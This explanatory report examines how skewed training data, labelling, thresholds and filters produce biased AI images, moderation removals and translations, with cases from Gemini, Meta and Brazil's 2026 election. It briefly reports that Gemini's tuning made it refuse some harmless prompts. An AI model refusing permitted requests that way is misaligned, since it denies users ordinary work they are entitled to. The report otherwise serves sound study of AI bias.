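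The caricature could have come from the training pictures, from an instruction to make advertisements more eye-catching, or from both. Viewers saw it under Finji's name, much as readers see a bad translation under the author's name. Unlike a WhatsApp user, who can look at a sticker before sending it, Finji had no chance to see the image before viewers did.

Meta's current image generator, Muse Image, reaches far more people than most of the tools in these tests. It launched in July 2026 on WhatsApp and Instagram, which each have more than three billion users, and it can also make pictures from photographs on public Instagram accounts, according to The News International's *Meta brings AI image generator to Instagram, WhatsApp* (2026). The failures of 2023 and 2024 are not evidence about this newer model. Meta's summary of the model's training data, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026),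 uses a form that records the amount of each type of data as a range, which can't show how many pictures of Palestinians include weapons.

### When Gemini and Meta overcorrected

In early February 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini began generating images of people, a feature Google switched off about three weeks later. Generic requests had produced images of female popes and Black men in Nazi uniforms. According to Axios, the episode cut Google's market value by $80 billion, at least temporarily.

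Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for football players or a dog walker probably doesn't want to see a single ethnicity every time. The tuning did not account for requests that should not produce a range. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

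Raghavan's post sets out a sensible rule. A request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce a white veterinarian, a historical request should produce accurate history, and only a request that doesn't specify who to show should produce a variety of people. Gemini added variety without reliably distinguishing these kinds of request. Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning changed the model, the prompts that reached it, or both.

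Some critics blamed a "pro-diversity bias" in Google's culture, while others saw an honest attempt at variety that went wrong, according to Maginative's *Google Apologizes and Explains What Went Wrong with Gemini's Embarassing Image Generation*. Both could be true, but Meta made the same mistake, so Google's culture can't be the whole explanation.

On 1 March 2024, Axios tested Imagine, the image tool in Instagram and Facebook messages. The tool drew Black popes and a diverse group of American founding fathers. The prompt "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms, and "a group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women.

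These last two pictures suggest that software may have added the words "Asian women" to the prompt. A model that had learned variety from its training pictures would probably mix different people within a group instead of showing only Asian women. This is a guess, since Meta gave no explanation, but the quick repair also fits it. Changing an instruction takes minutes, whereas retraining a model usually takes much longer than a weekend. By the following Monday, the founding fathers looked more historically accurate and the football players resembled those in a Google image search, according to PetaPixel's *Meta’s AI Image Generator Accused of Making ‘Woke’ Pictures Like Google* (2024).

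### Four corrections and how they fail

The quickest correction is to block words. Meta's Imagine tool on Instagram rejected prompts containing "Nazi" or "slave", which prevents some vile pictures but also prevents a teacher from illustrating a lesson on slavery. It also rejected "pope", though for a while it produced images for "group of popes". When CNN typed "interracial couple", it got a message that the image could not be generated. If the phrase was blocked, this spared Meta an embarrassing picture but also excluded a large number of real couples.

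A platform may also block prompts without announcing it. The day after the first article on mixed couples, the reporter got error messages for "Asian man in suit" and "Asian woman smiling", and for Latino and African American men in suits. About forty minutes later the simple prompts worked again, but the tool still got mixed couples wrong. The Verge's *AI-generated Asians were briefly unavailable on Instagram* (2024) says Meta never explained the errors, so the cause may have been a temporary block or just a fault.

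Word lists also miss harmful requests, because a request can be hateful without containing a hateful word. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, investigated pictures that accompanied a conspiracy theory that Muslims were sabotaging Indian trains. The pictures showed apparently Muslim men putting large rocks on railway tracks, and "men", "rocks" and "railway" are all harmless words. When BOOM tested four image tools, Meta AI accepted even simple one-line hate prompts and produced the most photorealistic results.

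Hidden prompt rewriting is more precise. Before the image model receives a prompt, software adds details that the user left out, so "a doctor" might become "a female Indian doctor". If the software adds "female" to half of the requests for a doctor and "male" to the rest, about half of the doctors will be women, whatever the training pictures looked like. The company can change that proportion overnight without retraining the model.

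The method fails when the software doesn't detect that a prompt already implies a person's race. "A German soldier in 1943" doesn't specify a race, so a crude rule will add one, and the image model will follow the altered prompt. The user sees a strange picture and has no way of knowing that software changed the request.

Rewriting requests also leaves the model's stereotypes in place and may make them appear more often. Suppose the software adds "Indian" to 20% of requests for "a man", and the model gives 80% of Indian men a turban. Indian men in turbans will then appear in 16% of all pictures of men. The pictures will be somewhat more varied, but they will still stereotype Indian men.

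Balanced fine-tuning tries to change the model itself. Developers train it further on a smaller set of pictures chosen to be more balanced, such as pictures of Palestinian children playing football, reading and eating breakfast. This is the most direct remedy for an association between a nationality and weapons, because it supplies the ordinary pictures that the original captioned data lacked.

Someone has to think of each imbalance before this method can correct it. A set of pictures that balances men and women across a hundred occupations won't correct biased images for the word "Palestine". Covering 100 nationalities, two sexes and 50 activities takes 10,000 combinations, even without age or religion. The model may also apply the balance where it doesn't belong. If it has learned to draw soldiers of every race, it may draw the German army of 1943 that way, unless the new pictures also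 cover history.

Platforms can also filter finished images, using a classifier to withhold any that contain, for example, a child with a gun. This works even if nobody knows why the model drew the gun, and it would have been the obvious emergency measure for the Palestinian stickers. When the filter makes a mistake, a user loses one picture, whereas blocking a word prevents everyone from making images of that subject. If 20 in 100 stickers for "Palestinian boy" contained a gun, a perfect filter would remove those 20, and blocking the phrase would remove all 100.

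But a filter that checks one picture at a time can't detect a fault that exists only in the proportions, so it would pass every picture of a person in a turban even if the tool made too many of them. It would probably also pass the man with the dollar sign, who might be a banker, unless it compared the picture with the prompt. That comparison could also catch the missing white wife, but the filter would have to infer people's race from their faces, which software does poorly.

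A sensible platform would use a filter to stop the worst pictures immediately while developers repair the training data. Blocking words makes sense for a few hours, but a lasting block on the name of a people treats that name as an obscenity.

### What should an unspecified prompt show?

A disagreement about what the right picture would be underlies the technical problems. A user who types "a married couple" hasn't specified race, age or country, and people defend at least four ways for the tool to choose them.

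One approach is to match real-world proportions. About 19% of pictures made for American requests would then show an interracial couple, and about 57% of four-picture sets would include at least one. A major advantage is that this misleads no one. But someone must decide whether to use proportions from the user's country or the whole world, and accurate proportions can repeat an injustice. For example, if few of a country's judges are women, girls there will keep seeing mostly male judges in schoolbooks illustrated this way.

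Another option is to mirror the training data without adjusting who appears in the images. The company still influences whom the tool shows, because it collected and filtered the pictures. The result isn't neutral either, since captions overrepresent whatever their writers found worth mentioning. This option may still appeal to people who distrust Google's or Meta's politics, understandably so after the inaccurate images of popes.

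Google aimed to show variety, which is reasonable for a product with users in every country. More people see someone like themselves, and nobody has to determine the correct percentage of women in pictures of plumbers. Critics reply that a picture can mislead by showing equality where there is none. This objection is much stronger for historical images than for a cartoon of someone walking a dog.

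The last option is to follow the user's locale, so that a request for a kitchen produces an Indian kitchen in India and a Nigerian one in Nigeria. This would correct the American default for millions of people with little effort. It would work less well for minorities and migrants, who may get images typical of the country's majority, and it wouldn't help with prompts about other places, such as a Norwegian user's request for an image of a Palestinian boy.

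These rules conflict over couples, judges and kitchens, but much less over the pictures that caused the scandals. The armed boy and the dollar sign would be acceptable only under a strict policy of mirroring the data, and only if the data really looked like that. The rules for open prompts don't apply to the white wife, because the user had asked for her.

For open-ended prompts, variety within the user's locale seems the best default, but historical accuracy and explicit requests should take priority. Platforms could also show users any words the software adds to their prompts and let users delete them. Someone who wanted a historically accurate pope could then see "female" in the prompt and delete it.

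## How does biased data distort decisions about which posts to remove?

A moderation classifier gives each post a score, and the platform acts when the score passes a threshold. If biased training data raises the scores of posts in a dialect, its speakers lose more posts than other people do, although each removal looks like an isolated mistake.

### From labels to removals

To predict the labels that people would choose, a classifier first converts each post into a list of numbers. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers of this form:

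P(label | post) ∝ exp(w · h + b)

h is the list of numbers for the post, and w and b are weights that the classifier learns for each label during training. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the software divides each label's value by the total over all labels to get probabilities that add up to 100%. The formula does not include the platform's rule, so if the labellers consistently misapplied the rule, even a perfectly trained classifier will misapply it too.

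Platforms usually let software act alone on posts that a classifier scores as very likely to break the rules, and leave uncertain cases to moderators. Elswah (2024), in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media*, reports that TikTok makes an exception for accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers and has only people review their posts. Decisions about ordinary users' posts therefore depend more on the classifier.

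### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 posts break a rule. A classifier catches 90% of those posts and wrongly flags 5% of the permitted ones. In a dialect it handles worse, it still catches 90% but wrongly flags 10% of permitted posts.

| | Main language | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rule | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Of these, flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 49,500 | 99,000 |
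| All flags | 58,500 | 108,000 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 15% | 8% |

When there are 99 permitted posts for every violation, a system that catches 90% of violations and clears 95% of permitted posts is wrong in about 85% of its flags. In the dialect, another 49,500 people have a permitted post flagged, and the platform catches no additional violations. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it still catches 9,000 violations, the system could flag only 1,000 permitted posts, or about 0.1% of them.

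Precision also depends on how common violations are. If only 0.2% of posts broke the rule, the same classifier, with its 5% false-positive rate, would be right about 1,800 of the 51,700 posts it flagged, or 3.5%. Low precision in one language therefore does not show that the classifier is biased against it. Comparing false-positive rates between languages is a better test.

Reviewers can catch wrong flags before a platform removes posts, but this takes a lot of work. One TikTok moderator told Elswah they reviewed about 170 videos a day. At that pace, one person would need 344 working days to check 58,500 flags, so platforms have a strong reason to let software remove posts without human review.

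### Labels that penalise a dialect

The best-known evidence concerns African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective, a toxicity-scoring tool from Google's parent company, gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. It gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in the dialect and is inoffensive, a score of 95%.

Sap and colleagues looked for the source of such scores in two sets of tweets that online workers had labelled and that researchers often use for training. One set had about 25,000 tweets and the other about 100,000. Software estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be in African American English. The workers had more often labelled tweets with higher estimates as offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the smaller set) or abusive (0.35 in the larger one).

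The correlation could partly reflect how researchers chose the tweets. To build the smaller set, they started from 1,000 terms in a database of hate speech vocabulary, so they may have collected unusually rude examples of the dialect. But the classifiers trained on these sets also flagged tweets that the workers had considered harmless. The classifier trained on the smaller set labeled 46.3% of the non-offensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. For the larger set, the rates of wrongly predicted abuse were 26.0% and 4.5%.

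Since the workers had labelled these tweets correctly, the classifier must have learned from other examples to treat the dialect's vocabulary as a warning sign. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that a model can learn and amplify such a link even when every label is right.

The first classifier also favoured white users by passing 7.9% of the hateful or offensive tweets in white-aligned English as harmless, compared with only 1.1% of those in African American English. Yet its overall accuracy was higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. Overall accuracy can hide this kind of bias. The workers had labelled nearly all of the African American English tweets in the test offensive, so wrongly flagging almost half of the few harmless ones barely lowered the overall accuracy.

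The 46.3% does not estimate what happens on a platform, because about 77% of the tweets in the smaller set were labelled "offensive" and a classifier trained on them is more likely to apply that label. On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, the gap was smaller but still large. The classifiers were about twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive or abusive. When the researchers used tweets from people who had stated their race, Black authors' tweets were 1.5 times as likely as white authors' to be labelled offensive. These comparisons assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in each dialect, which the researchers acknowledge they did not establish.

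Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on each of five labelled sets of tweets. All of them predicted abuse at substantially higher rates for tweets in African American English, so the problem doesn't come from one badly made dataset.

An experiment by Sap and colleagues shows that labelling instructions affect how often workers judge tweets to be offensive. They gave 1,351 tweets to separate groups of online workers, with five judgements per tweet in each group. Workers who had no information about dialect said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers who saw the likely dialect, and 30.1% among those who were asked to consider the author's likely race. About three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened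 their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, changing the instructions is a cheap improvement that alters the labels before a classifier can learn from them.

Labellers' attitudes also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate posts in African American English as racist. They were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the summary in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Contrary to the researchers' expectations, labellers' race made no difference to their ratings of the dialect, so a more diverse team may not be enough to correct the labels.

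### Labellers who can't read the post properly

For many languages, a more basic problem is that the people labelling posts don't fully understand what the posts say. Elswah studied the Arabic dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, which have more than 100 million speakers. The study combined 14 interviews, five focus groups and a survey of 111 users. The interviewees included six current or former moderators and six people who had worked at Meta, TikTok, YouTube or Twitter.

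Moderators for both TikTok and Meta said they had to judge posts from any Arab country, whatever their own dialect. The word *qar'a* means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia, and such differences are much more serious when the word is an insult. One moderator blamed most mistakes on a poor understanding of the language. Firms that label training data often also have people judge posts in dialects other than their own, so the misunderstanding affects future classifiers as well as the post under review. TikTok moderators also had between 20 seconds and a minute for each video, and mistakes could reduce their pay.

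Moderation systems also make worse decisions because their datasets contain too few examples of Arabic written in Latin letters and numerals or mixed with French, both common in North Africa. A researcher at a social media company told Elswah that models trained on Moroccan or Algerian Arabic performed worse than those trained on formal Arabic because there was too little data in those dialects.

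Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) found similar problems elsewhere when they interviewed 22 specialists for *Think Outside the Data*. The specialists worked on Tamil, Swahili, North African Arabic, Quechua and other languages, and four had experience at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok. One described a company that had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they did not understand. Companies try to send posts to moderators who know the language, but their software often identifies the language wrongly. For instance, it can mistake mixed Tamil and English for mixed Kannada and English, because the two Indian languages share many roots.

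Bad labels can also leave abuse online. Tamil researchers told Shahid and colleagues that some people use "shuttlecock" as a slur for Muslim women who wear a burka, but a labeller could easily take the word for a remark about badminton. Harassment victims who helped to label comments recognised "you are my sweetheart" as part of a familiar pattern of abuse, whereas the researchers expected mostly male gig workers to label it harmless. The right label depends on who sent the comment to whom, so a classifier that learned to remove the phrase everywhere would also remove many affectionate messages.

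Labellers who speak the same language sometimes disagree about whether a post is offensive because a word means different things in different regions. Developers often train a classifier on only one label per post, usually the majority's. If seven labellers come from a region where a phrase is harmless and three from a region where it is an insult, the training data records it as harmless, and the classifier learns to leave the insult up in the second region.

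Skewed associations in training data can distort moderation even if the labellers know the dialect. North African users noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu akbar" ("God is greatest"), which people say in prayer and to express joy. A Meta employee told Shahid and colleagues that the phrase appears in Western media mostly in stories about terrorism, and that models trained on such articles learn to associate the two. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes research from 2018 that found the same mechanism with words for identities, which models wrongly treat as signs of toxicity if too many of the training examples containing them are abusive.

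These interviews show that companies assign people to dialects they don't know, but they don't show how many wrong removals result. About 40% of Elswah's survey respondents said that a platform had removed or restricted something they posted. That isn't an error rate, because some of the posts probably broke the rules, and people whose posts had been removed or restricted may have been more willing to answer.

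### Old decisions and translations as new training data

Meta trains classifiers on reviewers' decisions, which can teach a classifier a lot about its mistakes, but only if the reviewers are very accurate.

In the dialect example above, reviewers receive 9,000 real violations and 99,000 permitted posts. If they judge 90% of each correctly, they will remove 8,100 violations and 9,900 permitted posts. If these decisions are then used as training data, 55% of the posts labelled as violations will be permitted ones. In the main language, where the classifier wrongly flags half as many posts, the share is 38%. Reviewers who don't know the dialect probably judge less than 90% of posts correctly, which would make the dialect's share even higher.

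The 1,000 violations that the classifier missed reach a reviewer only if a user reports them. If engineers treat unreported posts as harmless, the next classifier learns to miss the same kind of abuse. User reports also add bias. Some North Africans told Elswah that they organise mass reporting to bring down accounts they consider abusive. A hurried reviewer who accepts these reports creates many wrong labels about one person or group.

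Companies also fill gaps in their training data with machine-translated text, according to specialists interviewed by Shahid and colleagues. Kenyan researchers complained that Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over the forms people use now. Quechua researchers objected to companies' reliance on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts. A classifier could be trained on a large amount of such Swahili or Quechua text that includes few examples of how people insult each other today.

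Another option is to translate each post into English and score the translation with an English classifier. Even a perfect classifier would then judge the post by its translation, errors included, and would pass the Burmese call to kill as a remark about a rainbow. A human reviewer who relies on the same translation is not an independent check. None of the removals described here is known to have resulted from classifying a translation.

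### One day of tweets in eight languages

Researchers usually test classifiers on collections in which hate speech is far more common than on a real platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used random tweets instead, all posted on 21 September 2022. It sampled 20,000 from each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three people labelled every tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

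The table gives average precision, which is calculated by ranking the tweets by score and averaging the precision at each hateful tweet down the list. A perfect ranking gets 100%, and a random one gets about the share of tweets that are hateful, roughly 0.7% here. The first two columns of figures are for the public model that did best on the real tweets.

| Language | Best model, research datasets | Same model, real tweets | Better of two language models, real tweets |
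|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 37.7% | 7.3% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 34.1% | 7.6% |
| German | 64.3% | 19.3% | 5.9% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | 11.1% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 10.2% | 2.0% |
| English | 58.9% | 10.1% | 4.6% |
| Turkish | 31.4% | 6.5% | 4.5% |

The five European languages average 23.1% on real tweets and the other three 9.3%. French and Spanish account for much of the difference, and English did no better than Arabic, so the gap isn't simply a result of some languages being neglected. Some of the variation also comes from how common hate was. Only 0.3% of Indonesian tweets were hateful, compared with 1.0% of German tweets, so the best Indonesian model improved more on chance than the best German one did.

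Across the 12 languages and countries, performance correlated strongly (0.76) with how closely the targets of hate in research datasets matched the targets on Twitter. Its correlation with the amount of labelled data was negative and not statistically significant. Political hate, for example, was common in English tweets but rare in English datasets, while Indian datasets matched Indian tweets better. The best score for India was 42.9%, compared with 12.3% for the United States. Twelve data points are too few to establish the cause, but they suggest that adding labelled posts would help little if their targets don't match those on Twitter.

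Results from Nigeria support the use of local data more directly. A classifier built for Nigerian tweets scored 30.9%, compared with 8.6% for Perspective. Some of that advantage may come from shared definitions, since the HateDay labellers partly followed the guidelines used to train the Nigerian classifier.

Many of the false positives were offensive but not hateful. Such tweets made up, on average, almost a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. The models also flagged tweets that quoted hate speech to object to it, which is a serious fault in a moderation system because it silences people who argue against the abuse.

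Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the public models are too inaccurate to remove posts without human review. To find more than 80% of the hateful tweets, reviewers would have to check at least 10% of all tweets, which came to 5.1 million a day in English. If they checked 1%, they would find only 20–40% of the hateful tweets in most languages. Platforms may do considerably better because they have private models and extra information, such as a user's history. The estimates for some countries are rough; the Kenyan sample, for example, contained just 31 hateful tweets.

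### A lower threshold for Palestinians

A platform can also treat groups differently after training, by setting different thresholds for them. The Wall Street Journal reported such a case in *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta made its automatic filters stricter. Comments from the Palestinian territories remained a problem, according to a Meta manager, so the company tightened the filters again only there.

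Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta first lowered the threshold from 80% to 40% across the region, then to 25% for Palestinians. Some Muslim employees protested on an internal forum.

If the scores are accurate probabilities, a comment at the 80% threshold has a one-in-five chance of being within the rules, and one at the 25% threshold has a three-in-four chance. The choice of threshold also implies a judgement about how harmful each error is. Hiding comments at 80% makes sense if wrongly hiding one is four times as bad as missing a violation, while hiding them at 25% makes sense only if missing a violation is three times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment. Moving between these thresholds changes the relative weight of the two errors twelvefold.

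Meta said that more comments from the Palestinian territories broke its rules, and that it needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. There is some logic to this, because if a classifier scores real threats in one dialect too low, a uniform threshold will leave more of those threats online. But Meta's explanation does not address the permitted comments that it hid by lowering the threshold.

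The scores may not have been accurate. The Journal reported that Meta's tools had trouble with Palestinian Arabic, and BSR had already warned that Meta's classifiers were probably less accurate for that dialect. If the scores were twice as high as they should have been, only one in eight comments scored at 25% would break the rules. A lower threshold does the most harm where the training data is worst, because more decisions then depend on unreliable scores.

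Hebrew had the opposite problem. Meta acknowledged internally that it had not been using its Hebrew classifier for hostile speech on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data, according to The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023), which cites the Journal's article. The same shortage of data can therefore lead a company to remove too much in a language where it uses the classifier and too little in one where it doesn't. Documents from a former employee indicated that Meta had a system for measuring how well its Arabic moderation worked but none for Hebrew, according to The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024).

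The Intercept also saw hidden comments containing only flags, hearts or hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Meta said it hid the Palestinian flag only in offensive contexts and had no special policy for it. A 25% threshold is a plausible reason for hiding three flags, but nobody outside Meta can check the scores.

Meta did confirm a similar change to a different classifier, the one for graphic violence. It told the Oversight Board that it had lowered the threshold for content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, and by 11 December 2023 it had not restored the old level. In its *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, the Board overturned the removal of a video showing dead and injured people after a strike on or near a Gaza hospital. Software had removed the video and rejected the user's appeal, both times based on a classifier score. The Board said that the lower threshold may have contributed. When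 the same kind of software also decides the appeal, the appeal can't correct a bias in that software.

### Language models as reviewers in 2026

Meta has since begun to replace the human reviewers in this process. Language models were handling about half of its review requests by June 2026, and the company aims to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Wallace's *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the figure to staff, but the target covers only some categories of content. People still usually handled appeals, according to 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), and the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

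A language model can apply a written rule to a post without first learning from thousands of labelled examples, so it depends less on moderators' labels unless the company trains it further on their decisions. But it keeps the associations it learned from web text, such as the one between an Arabic prayer and terrorism. Some researchers told Shahid and colleagues that language models often misjudged posts that mixed languages when the spelling and vocabulary suggested a non-Western author.

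There is a good case for the change. The moderators Elswah interviewed earned $400 to $600 a month and had suffered from anxiety, depression and insomnia. A model doesn't get tired after 170 videos. Current language models also handle many Arabic dialects fairly well, perhaps better than a Tunisian moderator handles a post from Yemen. Meta says its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations.

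Both figures are averages, and Meta's statement doesn't break either down by language. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in a dialect. If language models cut the English mistakes by 20%, to 720, and increase those in the dialect by 50%, to 150, the total falls by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, even though the dialect's speakers are worse off. The largest gains could equally be in small languages, where human review was weakest. Meta could settle the question by publishing error rates for each language and major dialect, along with the number of posts tested.

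Employees' accounts are less reassuring. Several told The Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that mistakes had become harder to fix. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). These employees may have seen an unrepresentative set of failures, and people whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reasons to dislike the systems replacing them. But they also see individual cases that don't show up in an average.

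Some automation failures do not involve language. Meta, for example, attributed its October 2026 suspension of the No Kings protest coalition's Instagram account to network security software.

HateDay is one public comparison of language models across languages, but it doesn't compare dialects of Arabic. The two language models it tested, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, did worse than the best trained classifier in every language except Turkish, where Aya beat the best classifier built for Turkish but not Perspective. In Arabic, Llama scored 1.2% and Aya 2.0%. Both were small 2024 models, and the researchers tried only one prompt, so these scores are a poor guide to how well Meta's current systems perform.

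A useful new test would give a current model the same permitted posts in several dialects, with and without a note naming the dialect. Human labellers were less likely to find African American English offensive when they saw such a note, and naming the dialect greatly improved GPT-4.1-mini's translations into Palestinian Arabic. A note might also help a model that reviews posts, if the platform identifies the dialect correctly.

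Replacing many reviewers with one model also changes the pattern of mistakes. If one moderator in ten misunderstands a harmless Algerian phrase, about a tenth of the posts containing it will be removed, and a second reviewer will usually spot the error. A model that misunderstands the phrase may remove nearly all of them, and running the same model again won't correct the error. Such a consistent error is easier to find and fix, but only if someone who knows Algerian Arabic is still checking the model's decisions.

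## How can one tell whether training data caused a failure?

Someone who gets a false translation or a refused picture sees only the result, and different faults can produce the same result. The training data may be skewed, or the people who labelled it may have misread the rule. The platform may have set a threshold too low, an engineer may have written a filter with a gap, or unrelated software may have broken. Sometimes the main fault is in the interface, as when a feed shows an unreliable translation without the original.

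These causes tend to leave different traces.

| Cause | What one would expect to see | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Errors that depend on context and take varied forms | "Palestinian terrorists" on Instagram |
| Labels | Software repeats a mistake that reviewers also make | The Burmese post about "ta-yote" |
| Threshold | The same score leads to different action in different places | Hidden comments from the Palestinian territories |
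| Hand-written filter | One exact word brings the same refusal every time | Meta AI and the name "Lula" |
| Software fault | The wording makes no difference | Shared videos that stop after six seconds |
| Interface design | Readers take the model's words for the author's | Grok's default translations |

The causes can also overlap. A filter that recognises famous people may itself be a trained model, and its faults could come from its training data.

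### Evidence that separates the causes

The easiest test is to change one word of the input and keep the rest, which is roughly what the Instagram user did when he deleted "Palestinian" and the flag from his profile. If the output changes, the word matters, but the cause could be either a list of banned names or an association learned from training data. Rewording the input helps to distinguish them, because a simple list misses synonyms and misspellings, while a learned association usually extends to related words.

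Searching the training text shows whether it contains the suspected pattern. The best evidence is an exact copy of the faulty output. Guerreiro and colleagues, for example, found toxic sentences from Tamil translations word for word in web collections. Word counts are weaker evidence and need a comparison. If 10,000 sentences pair a nationality with weapons, that is half of the sentences mentioning the nationality if there are 20,000 of them, but only 0.05% if there are 20 million.

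A third method traces an output back to the examples that made it more likely. Each training step on an example z slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, and the adjustment also affects other outputs. For a small step, the effect on a bad output y is approximately:

change in error on y ≈ −η (g_y · g_z)

The "error" falls as the model gives y a higher probability. g_y and g_z list how quickly the errors on y and z would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed, and η is the step size. If the product g_y · g_z is positive, training on z made the bad output y more probable. Engineers can rank the training examples by this product and read the top few hundred. The ranking is approximate, and it may favour examples that share words with the output over those that taught the model the pattern.

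Retraining the model on different data comes closest to proving that the original data caused a failure. In the earlier invented example, the model assigned "hurt them" a higher probability (71%) than the greeting. If engineers retrained it on text in which the two phrases were equally common, that probability would fall to about 33%. If they instead kept the skew but added many examples of the dialect word, it could fall to about 9%.

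Filling the coverage gap or correcting the skew would fix the translation. The error depended on both, so it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause. Retraining is also difficult in practice because training involves random choices, so two models trained on identical data can differ. Engineers therefore need several runs of each version, which is expensive for a large model, and a smaller model used as a substitute may not make the same mistake.

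None of this would reveal a missing filter entry or a badly chosen threshold. To find those, an investigator needs the platform's current and past settings and its logs.

### Why outsiders rarely get past the inputs

Searching, tracing and retraining all require access to the training text. Tracing also requires the model's weights, and retraining also requires the training code and a lot of computing power. Stable Diffusion and LAION are open enough for this work, but Meta would not name the model behind Instagram's translations.

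Outsiders can only investigate by changing the inputs. They may not have long to do it, because once a company alters its system, nobody outside can test the version that failed. A dated record of the exact wording is therefore much more useful than a later description of what the tool did.

Companies have some good reasons to keep training data and filter lists secret. Training data can contain personal information, and publishing a filter list would help people evade the filter. But with this secrecy, the company accused of a failure holds nearly all the evidence about its cause.

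### Brazil's "future president"

In October 2026 Brazil held a presidential runoff between the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Flávio Bolsonaro, a senator and son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro. On 10 October Lula's campaign complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent. According to Wallace, the petition and later filings cited user comments such as "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!"), which Meta's software had translated as "Flávio future president!!"

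Training data could easily produce this error. "Future president" is surely far more common than "future prisoner", especially beside the name of a presidential candidate. The Portuguese words *presidiário* and *presidente* also begin with the same six letters, so a translator that splits words into pieces may have treated them as closely related. A general shortage of Portuguese text is a poor explanation, since Portuguese is a major language and *presidiário* is an ordinary word.

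Two substitutions would help separate the explanations. The first would replace "Flávio" with an unknown person's name, say "Renato". If Renato also became a future president in the translation, the candidate's name would not be needed to explain the error, and confusion between the two words would be the more likely cause. The second would restore "Flávio" and replace *presidiário* with *detento*, another word for a prisoner. If he still became a future president, the association with his name would look more important than the spelling.

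Putting "Lula" in the sentence would test fairness, but it would be a poor way to find the cause. Lula was president, and he had also spent time in prison in 2018 and 2019 on convictions that the Supreme Court later annulled, so the web has a lot of text that pairs his name with both words. A translator could therefore get the insult right for Lula and wrong for Flávio without anybody at Meta having intended it.

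The example comes from one side's court filings, so it can't show how often the error happened or whether similar errors helped Lula. Its effect on the vote was probably small, because most Brazilian voters didn't need an English translation. Meta responded to the campaign's complaints in general by blaming technical errors, which could mean a skewed model or some other fault.

### Campaign logos for one candidate

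The evidence about pictures is much better because journalists tested the tool while it was still failing. On the morning of 14 October, after users had complained, BBC News Brasil asked Meta AI, the company's assistant, for a logo with the name Flávio and his ballot number, 22, and got one within seconds. The same request with "Lula" and his number, 13, failed. Adding the word "vote" to the request worked for Flávio but not for Lula. *Meta promete mudança em sua IA após acusações de favorecimento* (Prazeres and Toledo, 2026) also reports the most useful test, in which Meta AI refused a request for a logo with "Bolsonaro" and 22.

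This result is hard to explain as simple favouritism towards Flávio's side, since the tool refused his surname and number. It is consistent with a filter that recognised "Lula" and "Bolsonaro" as politicians but treated "Flávio" as an ordinary first name. Skewed training pictures are an unlikely cause, because the requests were for lettering and a number, which the model could draw.

The reporters also asked the assistant to explain its behavior. It said that an extra filter protected very famous people and that "Flávio" was not well known enough to trigger it. That may be right, but a chatbot can write a plausible explanation without access to the filter, so its answer is not independent evidence.

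Meta gave a similar account. The company said that it had temporarily barred the tool from making images of candidates to comply with Brazil's election rules, and that it was now extending the block to requests that used only a first name and a ballot number. *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026) reports the company's later statement that a loophole involving generic first names and ballot numbers had let users generate images for Flávio for a day longer than for Lula.

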